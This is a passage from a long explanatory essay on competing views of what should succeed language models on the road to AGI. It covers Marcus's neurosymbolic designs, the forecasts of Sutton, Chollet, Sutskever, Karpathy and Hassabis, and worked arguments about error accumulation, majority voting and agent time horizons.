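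*The Algebraic Mind* also argues that minds keep records of individuals, separate from what they know about kinds of things. If someone chips one of two identical cups, general knowledge about cups won't help anyone find the damaged one. A program can store "cup 1: chipped" and "cup 2: intact" and update either entry alone. LeCun's proposed memory would also keep an entry for each object, but in learned numbers.

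Symbolic programs can also search through possible steps in order, keeping a list of what they have tried, and verify each step, rejecting any that breaks a rule. Verification gives engineers a guarantee that training alone has not provided. In August 2024, according to Infobae, OpenAI wanted its model to give answers in an exact format, like a form with fixed fields. Training got the model to 93% on the company's own test, and it reached 100% when engineers added a programmed rule that blocked any departure from the format. The rule guarantees only the format, so an answer can still be false.

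Marcus does not want to go back to symbolic systems alone. The expert systems of the 1980s held a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. They could not learn, and they failed in unforeseen situations. Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984, now holds more than 25 million statements of common sense, such as "people love their children", which is not true of everyone. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea", though she uses symbols where they make her robots better. Marcus wrote a paper with Lenat in 2023 on what language models might learn from Cyc, and he thinks a neural network should handle the messy input that the older systems could not.

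### Three ways to join the parts

In the first design, a neural network makes proposals and a symbolic system checks them. Marcus's favourite example is AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. A much easier theorem, that the three angles of any triangle ABC add up to 180°, can show how the two parts divide the work.

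The symbolic engine starts with the triangle and two rules:

- Angles that lie side by side along a straight line add up to 180°.
- For any points P, Q, R and S: if PQ is parallel to RS, and P and S lie on opposite sides of the line QR, then angle PQR = angle QRS.

The engine cannot apply them yet, because the figure contains no parallel lines and no angles side by side along a straight line. It needs a new element, but there are infinitely many points and lines it could add. Based on the many proofs in its training, the language model then suggests drawing a line through A parallel to BC and marking a point D on it on B's side and a point E on C's side.

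Now the second rule applies with P = D, Q = A, R = B and S = C, which gives angle DAB = angle ABC. It applies again with P = E, Q = A, R = C and S = B, which gives angle EAC = angle ACB. By the first rule, the three angles at A along the new line add up to 180°, so

angle ABC + angle BAC + angle ACB = 180°

and the proof is complete. The engine used one rule twice with different points in the same places, which is the purpose of a variable. If the model had suggested the midpoint of BC instead, the engine would have reached no proof and asked for another idea. A bad suggestion costs time but can't produce a false theorem.

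In July 2024 an improved AlphaGeometry and a companion, AlphaProof, reached silver-medal standard on the Olympiad's questions. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Marcus admired the result but called it a cheat that people had translated the questions into formal mathematics beforehand.

The second design gives that translation to the network. In Logic-LM, a language model turns a question into logical formulas, and a solver works out the answer. In PAL, the model writes a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. The weak point is the translation. If the model is told that Ann is older than Bob and Bob is older than Carl, it should write older(Ann, Bob) and older(Bob, Carl). If it reverses both pairs, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong formulas and conclude that Carl is older than Ann.

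Marcus and Lenat tried something like this with GPT-3, asking it to translate a question about touching a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output looked right at first, but one of its statements treated the date as the thing that did the touching. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so the example shows a type of mistake but is little evidence of how often current models make it.

Jiayuan Mao, who trained with Kaelbling, uses a neural network to list the objects in a picture and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says a network alone needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her hybrid needs a tenth as many, and still reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. The hybrid has to learn from examples what rubber and green things look like, but not how to combine that information to answer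 a question.

In the third design, engineers build rules into the network's training. Suppose a network looks at a simple signal and outputs a probability p that the red light is on and a probability q that the green light is on, and engineers know that exactly one of them always is. Treating the two as independent, the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

and the training procedure adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that number. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 the probability is 0.42 and the penalty about 0.87. If q falls to 0.1, the probability rises to 0.82 and the penalty drops to about 0.20, so training pushes the network towards answers that obey the rule. But it only pushes. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network may break such a rule after training, or learn a property other than the one its engineers had in mind.

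LeCun's main objection concerns this third design. He argues that logic is incompatible with the way networks are trained, because training relies on small adjustments and a logical statement is either true or false, with no values in between. Marcus calls that a failure of imagination. The penalty above is one answer, since it replaces true and false with probabilities, though it also loses the guarantee. The objection hardly applies to the other two designs. The language model in a program like AlphaGeometry can learn from finished proofs without passing adjustments through the engine.

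Richard Sutton, the computer scientist who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", thinks the lesson still applies and that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic part is probably a mistake. This is a good argument against writing down common sense by hand, but a weaker one against using a proof checker or the rules of chess, which don't go out of date as computers improve. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves.

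### What Marcus means by a world model

LeCun and Marcus both say language models lack a world model. LeCun means a neural network that makes its predictions in learned numerical representations, while Marcus means an explicit description of what exists in a situation and which rules hold there.

In his chess example, the world model consists of the board, the pieces, the rules and a history of the moves, since repeating a position can lead to a draw. If a white bishop on c4 takes a pawn on f7, the program changes the bishop's entry, deletes the pawn's and leaves the other pieces' entries unchanged. It can still track the position accurately after a hundred moves. Marcus told Greene that a chess cartridge for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console, can beat ChatGPT. He added that ChatGPT makes illegal moves even though its training data include chess books and the rules. He did not say which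 version of ChatGPT he meant, so this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

A model of this kind suits chess better than it suits LeCun's robot arm. Nobody can write down how every cup slides on every surface, so a network that learned from video would probably do better with the arm. But a learned predictor that is slightly wrong at each step is a poor way to track chess pieces.

Programmers can build a world model into a system when the rules are few and known, but Marcus thinks the hardest open problem is getting a machine to construct one for itself. His children, watching and reading *Harry Potter*, worked out that people can fly on broomsticks in that world but not in ours, and could then reason about what else was possible there. LeCun also wants a machine to learn its world model by observing, but he and Marcus disagree about the form that model should take. Marcus admits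 that no one knows how to get a machine to learn the kind he wants.

### Has the industry already done what he asked?

Marcus thinks AI companies have adopted neurosymbolic methods without saying so. He includes the code interpreters that let a chatbot run a program and the harnesses around coding agents, which he told Greene are "really symbolic AI". His main example is Claude Code. In its leaked source code, he singled out a 3,167-line section consisting largely of if-then conditions, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. In a post on X, he also counted 53 symbolic tools. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

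Some programmers replied that this usage makes "neurosymbolic" meaningless, because nearly all software uses if-then conditions. If ordinary code around a model makes a system neurosymbolic, they argued, then ChatGPT was neurosymbolic at launch, because ordinary code checked users' passwords. In their view, Marcus first claimed that language models were the wrong approach, then retreated to claiming that they need tools, which hardly anyone denies.

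Under one of the field's own classifications, even a plain language model would count as neurosymbolic, which doesn't help Marcus's case. The computer scientist Henry Kautz divided neurosymbolic systems into five types in a 2020 lecture. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the first type as using only a neural network to turn input symbols into output symbols, and words are symbols. Belle and Marcus are more careful than Marcus is in his newsletter. In a footnote, they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, and call the question nuanced.

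Marcus answers that he never proposed abandoning deep learning. He wrote on X that he had said explicitly in 2018, and again in his 2022 essay on deep learning hitting a wall, that deep learning would need symbolic supplements. He added that tool use and harnesses are such supplements. He regards the companies' turn to these tools as what he has recommended for 30 years, and denies seeing it as a failure.

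The record supports Marcus on what he said. But he does not address the other half of the objection, that such a broad definition makes his prediction very hard to get wrong. The amount of conventional code in a product also does not show how much that code contributes. Measuring its contribution requires changing either the model or the harness while holding the other fixed.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 games test, has measured the effects of both the harness and the model. Changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 37 points. With the same minimal harness throughout, Infobae reports, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November, and that improvement came from the models. Both the harness and the neural network inside it therefore matter a great deal. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says his team deletes instructions and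 code that each new model makes unnecessary, leaving little besides the visual interface, security, permissions and automatic checks. If that continues, the symbolic part of such products will consist mostly of limits and tests, while the planning moves into the model.

Marcus has also accused the companies of hiding this. Infobae's columnist rejects the charge because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles on harness engineering, although the word "symbolic" does not appear in the ones he checked.

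### What one could still test

Some of Marcus's claims are narrower than "AGI will be neurosymbolic", and experiments could disprove them. Belle and Marcus argue that reliable logical reasoning requires a solver "distinct from the LLM machinery". To test this, researchers can remove a model's code tools and give it problems with new names and more steps. The claim is wrong if the model remains as reliable as a solver.

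GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has made this claim harder to defend. ARC Prize found that Astra solved the games by writing a compact symbolic description of each one, recording the level, the direction a part was facing and the lengths of the mechanisms. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this extraordinarily vindicating after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models. The result does support him in one respect, because a leading system did better by using explicit symbols. But if a trained network can write and update such descriptions itself, engineers may not have to supply a separate symbolic part. Marcus would then be right about how reasoning works, but Amodei would be right about how to build a machine that reasons. Marcus added that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how Astra works, and that the key question is how robust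 the ability is.

Marcus expects the new systems to do best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate endless examples and check the answers, and much worse at judging a war or a new product. He thinks they are becoming specialised again, in a new way. If they improved as quickly at open-ended work as at programming, that would also be evidence against his view.

The most demanding test, which Marcus proposed in 2014, requires a machine to watch a film that is not in its training data and explain why the characters acted as they did, why a line is funny and where the irony lies. In late 2024, he told Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that language models sometimes get this roughly right but are far less reliable than an average viewer. The test has the advantage of not specifying how the machine is designed, so a pure language model could pass it and prove him wrong.

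### When he expects AGI

When Marcus has commented on timelines, he has mostly denied that AGI is close. In the interview with Hoffmann, he said that someone would eventually have a new and better idea, and that it "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". He did not estimate how long the work would take after that idea arrived.

In October 2025, Marcus told the Royal Society in London that society was making a trillion-dollar bet that AGI is near, according to R&D World. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, published the same month, Marcus (2025) called it delusional to think the current paradigm was close to AGI. He cited Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had put AGI a decade away, but gave no date of his own. In a December Axios article, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he said language models at least give people a chance to think about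 what a world with AGI would be like.

Marcus came closest to giving a date in an interview at Bug Bash 2026, an event for software developers. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, the host company's summary, lists the breakthroughs he considers necessary: better construction of world models, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to derive structured descriptions from raw data. He believes these will take at least a decade. That puts AGI in 2036 at the earliest, five years after the end of the period LeCun ruled out. The summary doesn't quote Marcus directly on the figure, which, like LeCun's, is a lower limit with no probability given.

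His other statements from 2026 concern whether particular products count as AGI. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, from April, discusses a hybrid robot system from Tufts University. In it, Marcus said that Claude Code was obviously not AGI and that the robot system was built for one purpose, whereas he wants a general one that can work out what each occasion needs. On 3 September he wrote that Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 was impressive but did not prove it was AGI, and he predicted that it would have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus replied that saying so without defining the term muddied the debate, and that Astra still fell short of the usual definitions. He did not say whether Astra had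 changed his estimate of a decade or more.

The interview that the Spanish broadcaster Gustavo Entrala published on 7 November makes Marcus's timeline less clear. Infobae's account of it gives no date for AGI. In that account, Marcus dismisses the companies' symbolic additions as patches and says "we have to start from zero". In April he had called the same kind of addition the first of his four steps, already taken. On that view, three steps remain and the companies can build on what they have. But if they have to start again, they have taken none of the four steps, and even 2036 looks early.

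## Other researchers who expect a different route

Richard Sutton, François Chollet, Ilya Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy and Demis Hassabis have shaped the field as much as LeCun and Marcus, and they also think present systems lack something that scale alone won't provide. These five want to build different things, and two of them would keep the language model, although sceptics often cite one another as allies.

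### Learning that continues in use

Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. He objects that language models learn from what people have written rather than from the results of their own actions, as animals do. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next word isn't a real goal, because it changes nothing in the world.

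He wants an agent that acts, receives rewards and goes on adjusting itself for as long as it runs. Temporal-difference learning, a method he published in 1988, shows how this can work without a teacher. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from each situation s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward on that step, s′ is the new situation, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the size of the correction. The same rule can predict time. Suppose a delivery robot estimates that a trip from the depot will take 30 minutes. After 10 minutes it is stuck in traffic and estimates that it needs another 35. The new total is 45 minutes, 15 more than the first estimate, so with α = 0.1 and γ = 1 the robot raises its estimate for the depot from 30 to 31.5 minutes. It makes this correction before it arrives, without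 being told how long the trip actually takes.

Companies already train language models with reinforcement learning, so Sutton is closer to current practice than his criticism suggests. But they normally do this before release and then don't change the network's parameters. If a customer corrects the model on Monday, she gets the same network on Tuesday, and it can recall the correction only from saved notes. Sutton wants systems that keep learning while in use. He gave no date for AGI in his remarks to *Nature* in November 2025, which *Scientific American* reprinted.

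Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI twice and ran AI at Tesla, has a similar complaint but proposes a different remedy. In October 2025 he told Patel that agents can't learn continually, so they won't remember what you tell them. He also thought they were poor at using a computer and at handling anything other than text. He imagines a smaller "cognitive core" that keeps a model's ways of thinking but forgets most of the facts it has memorised and looks them up when needed. It would also need something like sleep, to process recent experience and store what matters in its parameters.

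Karpathy called the remaining problems difficult but tractable, and he expected solving them to take about a decade, which points to 2035. He wanted to solve them by improving language models. Marcus cited Karpathy's remark but made his view sound less mild than it was.

One of the gaps Karpathy identified has since narrowed. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra largely on its ability to use a computer. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes during a long task and search earlier parts of its work. How much this helps depends on what a job requires. A new employee can learn a client's preferences from a good handover file, but nobody learns to play the violin that way. Notes may be enough if most work depends on information that can be written down, in which case Karpathy's estimate of a decade looks long. If much of it requires skills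 learned through practice, the model's parameters have to change, and his original problem remains. By February 2026 Karpathy had become more impressed with agents, writing that those for programming had barely worked before December and now did. His judgement was limited to programming, and he gave no new date for AGI.

### Programs built from a growing library

Chollet is a software engineer and co-founder of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Under this definition, a system that has mastered a thousand tasks through enormous amounts of training may be less intelligent than one that learns a new task in ten minutes.

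According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet credits the deep-learning successes of the 2010s largely to cheaper computing. He thinks these successes encouraged a belief in scale that led the field to blur the line between memorised skill and general intelligence. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

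Chollet's alternative is program synthesis, in which a machine solves a problem by writing a short program that fits the given examples. It assembles the program from a library of reusable pieces and adds any useful new pieces it finds, so later problems become easier. Chollet founded a laboratory, Ndea, to build such a system.

Adding combined operations to the library can greatly reduce the number of programs to search. Suppose the library holds 50 operations, such as rotating a picture or recolouring a shape, and the puzzle needs five of them in the right order. There are 50⁵, or about 312 million, possible programs. If the machine has met three of those steps together before and stored them as a single operation, the library has 51 entries but the solution needs only three steps, so the number of programs falls to 51³, or about 133,000. If a neural network can then narrow each step to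 the five most promising operations, and the right one is always among them, only 5³ = 125 programs remain.

The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the right pieces exist and that a program can be checked against clear examples. Both assumptions hold for grid puzzles. It is much harder to say what program would calm an angry customer, or how a machine could check that it had found one.

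In 2024, Chollet said on a podcast that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because money went into language models at the expense of other approaches (quoted by Afifi-Sabet in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, October 2026). In August 2025, however, he said his estimate for AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five, or roughly 2030.

### What changed in Chollet's forecast after GPT-6 Astra

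In September 2026, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI*, based on an article in The Decoder, reported that Astra had led Chollet to bring his AGI forecast forward. It gave neither the old date nor a new one. The forecast he can be shown to have missed was a narrower one about his own test.

Hacker News users quoted Chollet in a discussion under a comment by intenex. In February, before the release of ARC-AGI-3, he expected leading models to reach the top of its scale in "about one year". He added that scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories targeted the test directly. After Astra, he wrote that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise many people.

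Chollet did not apply the same factor to AGI. If he expected AGI around 2030, about four years remained in September 2026, and halving them would give 2028. There are two good reasons not to make that calculation for him. The first is his own caveat about targeting. A company can pass a particular test sooner without speeding up everything else.

The second is that whether the test counts as "saturated" depends on the harness. Astra came close to a perfect score only with the harness that improved its memory. With the foundation's standard harness, no model had reached the top of the scale by November, eight months after the test came out. By that stricter measure, Chollet's estimate of a year may be about right.

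Still, Chollet can't dismiss the result. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that when the test came out, he said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. His foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people to work out an unfamiliar game, even when they eventually solved it. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Chollet says language models lack efficient learning, so this counts against his view more than a high score alone would.

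The way Astra played partly supports Chollet's view, because it resembles program synthesis. Given a place to run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. But these tools were specific to each game, whereas Chollet's library is supposed to carry what a machine learns on one problem over to the next.

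Neither Chollet nor his co-founder Mike Knoop calls Astra AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Chollet has announced a fourth version of the test for early 2027.

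### More research on top of scale

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist during the years when it bet most heavily on scale. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superhuman AI without selling products along the way. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to an "age of research" with much bigger computers.

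He thinks generalization is missing. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but companies train their models like the first, with more and more practice on the kinds of problem that appear in tests.

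Sutskever said he had ideas about how to fix this but would not describe them. He did talk about value functions, which estimate how well things are going before the final result is known, much as V(s) does for Sutton's agent. He suggested that emotions may do something similar for people. His remarks hint at a mechanism that outsiders can't test.

He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to twenty years, or between about 2030 and 2045. He was thinking of something like a very bright teenager who knows little about any job but learns each one quickly after starting it. On its first day, such a system would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires it to outperform people at most valuable work. It would do much better by the standard LeCun and his co-authors prefer, which is how quickly a system learns something new.

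Hassabis is the least sceptical of the five. In December 2025 he said that companies must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of the final system and could be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer would also be needed. Present systems, he says, are inconsistent, don't learn continually and plan poorly over long periods. Google DeepMind works on both scaling and new methods, including learned simulators of the physical world, so he hasn't had to commit to one successor.

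At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, the same estimate as a year before. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including scientific creativity, so his date is early even though his target is demanding. Forecasters can infer little about a researcher's timeline from the claim that more breakthroughs are needed, because Hassabis and Marcus both make it, yet Marcus expects the breakthroughs alone to take at least until 2036.

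### Where the proposals conflict

These researchers disagree most sharply about whether AI needs symbolic methods. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. According to Scientific American, the vast majority said no, and most thought AI would need to rely heavily on symbolic methods. LeCun and Sutton also reject language models as the route to general intelligence, but LeCun considers neurosymbolic methods incompatible with the way neural networks learn, and Sutton thinks adding hand-crafted symbols is probably a mistake.

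Marcus wrote that Sutton had thanked him in September 2025 for his critiques of language models and agreed with them, which Marcus called "seismic". Two months later, Sutton told *Nature* that Marcus's proposed remedy was probably wrong. These statements are consistent, because Sutton can agree with Marcus about the problems with language models and disagree about how to solve them.

Sutton's objection applies mainly to symbols that people write by hand. Jiayuan Mao, who builds hybrids for robots, hopes for systems that "invent their own symbolic representation". Chollet's machine would do this whenever it added a piece to its library, and Astra did something similar when it made up a shorthand for its games. Sutton could accept all of these if the symbols were learned. LeCun's objection would remain, since it concerns how networks are trained. Chollet avoids that objection by searching for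 programs instead of adjusting them gradually, but the search has to stay small enough to finish.

Sutton and LeCun also disagree about where knowledge should come from. LeCun wants a machine to learn most of what it knows by watching, and he considers trial and error without a world model slow and dangerous. Sutton sees trying things and seeing what happens as the foundation of learning. Both would have the machine learn to predict the consequences of its actions, but a company following LeCun would start by collecting video, while one following Sutton would start by putting agents into an environment with rewards.

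These researchers also disagree about what to do with existing language models. Karpathy and Hassabis would build on them. Sutton sees little value in starting from human text, and Chollet thought in 2024 that the money spent on that approach was holding the field back. This disagreement affects timelines more than the choice between symbols and rewards does. Every improvement in current models shortens the remaining work if Karpathy is right, but if Sutton is right, it may do little for the machine he has in mind beyond helping researchers write its code.

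A forecaster therefore can't count these researchers as supporters of a single alternative, or treat LeCun's plan as more likely to work because Sutton shares his doubts. The researchers are also predicting dates for different kinds of machines.

| Person | Missing ingredient | Proposed successor | Date for AGI or its nearest equivalent | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Sutton | Learning from its own experience, without stopping | Reinforcement-learning agent that keeps learning in use | None given | September and November 2025 |
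| François Chollet | Efficient acquisition of new skills | Program synthesis with a growing library, guided by neural networks | About 2030; reportedly earlier since Astra, with no new figure | August 2025; September 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Generalization as good as a person's | Undisclosed new learning method | 5 to 20 years, for a system that learns as well as a person | November 2025 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Continual learning and memory | Language model with a compact core that stores new experience | About a decade | October 2025 |
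| Demis Hassabis | Consistency, continual learning and long-term planning | Scaled-up present methods plus one or two breakthroughs | 50% by the end of the decade | January 2026 |

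## Arguments from theory: accumulating errors, distribution shift and the limits of text

Researchers who disagree about what should succeed language models often give the same theoretical reasons for wanting a successor. Four of these arguments start from how a language model works or what data it learns from, and try to show that scale won't be enough. The strength of these arguments matters to forecasters because a proof that language models can't do something would rule out early dates for general intelligence, while an argument that they do it inefficiently would only mean they need more resources.

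### Errors that accumulate

LeCun put the first argument on a slide at New York University in March 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun granted that training can reduce e but argued that it can't reduce e to zero, so any long enough answer will fail. The slide, which PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reproduces, adds the condition "assuming independence of errors".

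The argument depends little on whether errors are independent. Let hₜ be the probability that the text goes wrong at token t, given that it has been right until then. The chance of reaching the end of n tokens without an error is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), whether or not the errors are independent. If every h is at least e, this product is at most (1 − e)ⁿ. The argument does depend on assuming that the error rate doesn't fall as the text gets longer and that the model never recovers from an error.

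Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the first of these. They think a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, decide whether a long text is right, while the context makes the others almost certain. Suppose key tokens go wrong 1% of the time and the rest never do. A text of 1,000 tokens with 100 key tokens is then correct 37% of the time, as before. If the text grows to 10,000 tokens, the result depends on how many of the new tokens are key:

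- If key tokens grow in proportion, to 1,000, the chance falls to 0.004%.
- If they grow with the square root of the length, to 316, it falls to 4%.
- If their number stays at 100, it stays at 37%.

Arbuzov and colleagues favour the second or third case, but they describe their paper as a synthesis and haven't measured how the number of key tokens grows. But they also cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If that percentage is the same for long and short texts, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, which is the first case.

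The assumption that a model can't recover from its errors is weaker. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal version of the argument, assumes a measure of error under which later tokens never bring a text closer to the reference answer. That suits an answer graded word by word, but not a chain of thought, where a model can write that 7 × 8 is 54 and correct itself two lines later.

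LeCun could reply that such a text never left the set of correct answers, since a correct ending was still possible. The formula then holds, but e now means the rate of mistakes that the model never repairs. That could be far lower than the rate of wrong tokens, which researchers can measure fairly easily. Suppose a model slips on one token in 1,000 and has a 1% chance of repairing the slip at each later token. As the text grows, the chance that it is in a correct state levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or 91%. If one slip in 100 is permanent, like sending an email to the wrong person, the exponential decline returns, but the chance of having made no permanent mistake takes 100,000 tokens to fall to 37%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the choice between these models of error as an empirical question.

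In experiments, models recover from some errors in their reasoning, but not enough to dismiss the problem of accumulating errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters by inserting errors into their reasoning. All the models could correct some of the errors, but all except DeepSeek's R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

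Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, in which case LeCun's formula is too optimistic. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the models had nothing to plan. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, almost never failed on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by turn 15. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. But versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong.

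Sinha and colleagues also rearrange LeCun's formula to find how long a task a model can complete. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete a task of ln 0.5 / ln p steps half the time. This length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

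### Voting and a task with a million steps

Engineers can also reduce errors from outside the model. Suppose it gets a step wrong 10% of the time, and software runs the step three times and takes the majority answer. The vote can fail only if at least two attempts are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance of getting through 20 steps without an error rises from 12% to 57%. This assumes that the three attempts fail independently. If they all share the same misunderstanding, the error rate stays at 10%.

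*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this much further with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special reasoning training, and called it separately for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Software threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and collected the rest until one was three votes ahead of every other.

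If the model is right with probability p and its errors are independent, the chance that the right move wins by a margin of k votes is at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, this gives about one wrong move in a billion and about a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole puzzle. Without voting, the chance of a perfect solution would be around 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need little more computation per step.

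The system solved the puzzle without an error, but the mistakes in individual votes weren't completely independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Throwing out long and badly formatted answers made these repeated mistakes less common. Voting after every move was essential, because the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of moves between votes. Sinha and colleagues, who took majority votes on whole answers, found only a marginal benefit.

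This result disproves the claim that accumulating errors must defeat any system built on a language model, but the Tower of Hanoi is an unusually convenient task. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move has one right answer, and a short conventional program solves the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question which important problems can be divided into steps this small. Someone planning a hospital would first have to decide what the steps were, and a majority vote would be little help if most of the attempts made the same mistake, such as leaving out a department.

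### Whether agents have a half-life

The argument about tokens has a counterpart for whole tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports time horizons. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each of those human minutes. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

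S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life. An agent with an even chance of finishing an hour's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two hours' work. It would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord took the model's good fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, and that agents recover poorly when one of them fails.

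The prediction was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon of 15 minutes was a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper behind the data, puts models' 80% horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of their 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the prediction was much too high. METR measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on its original set of tasks. The predicted 80% horizon is 32% of that, or 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, or 9%.

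Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/λ)^κ), in which the failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is lower. Hamilton estimated κ at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A value of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon 15% as long as the 50% horizon, while Opus 4.5's two horizons, taken alone, imply a κ of about 0.48. A falling failure rate would weaken LeCun's argument, because an agent that got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second.

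The same curve can appear even when an agent's failure rate does not fall during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the others. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 49 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes, a ratio of 15%, even though its failure rate is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that no curve of the kind METR and Hamilton fit, however accurate, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

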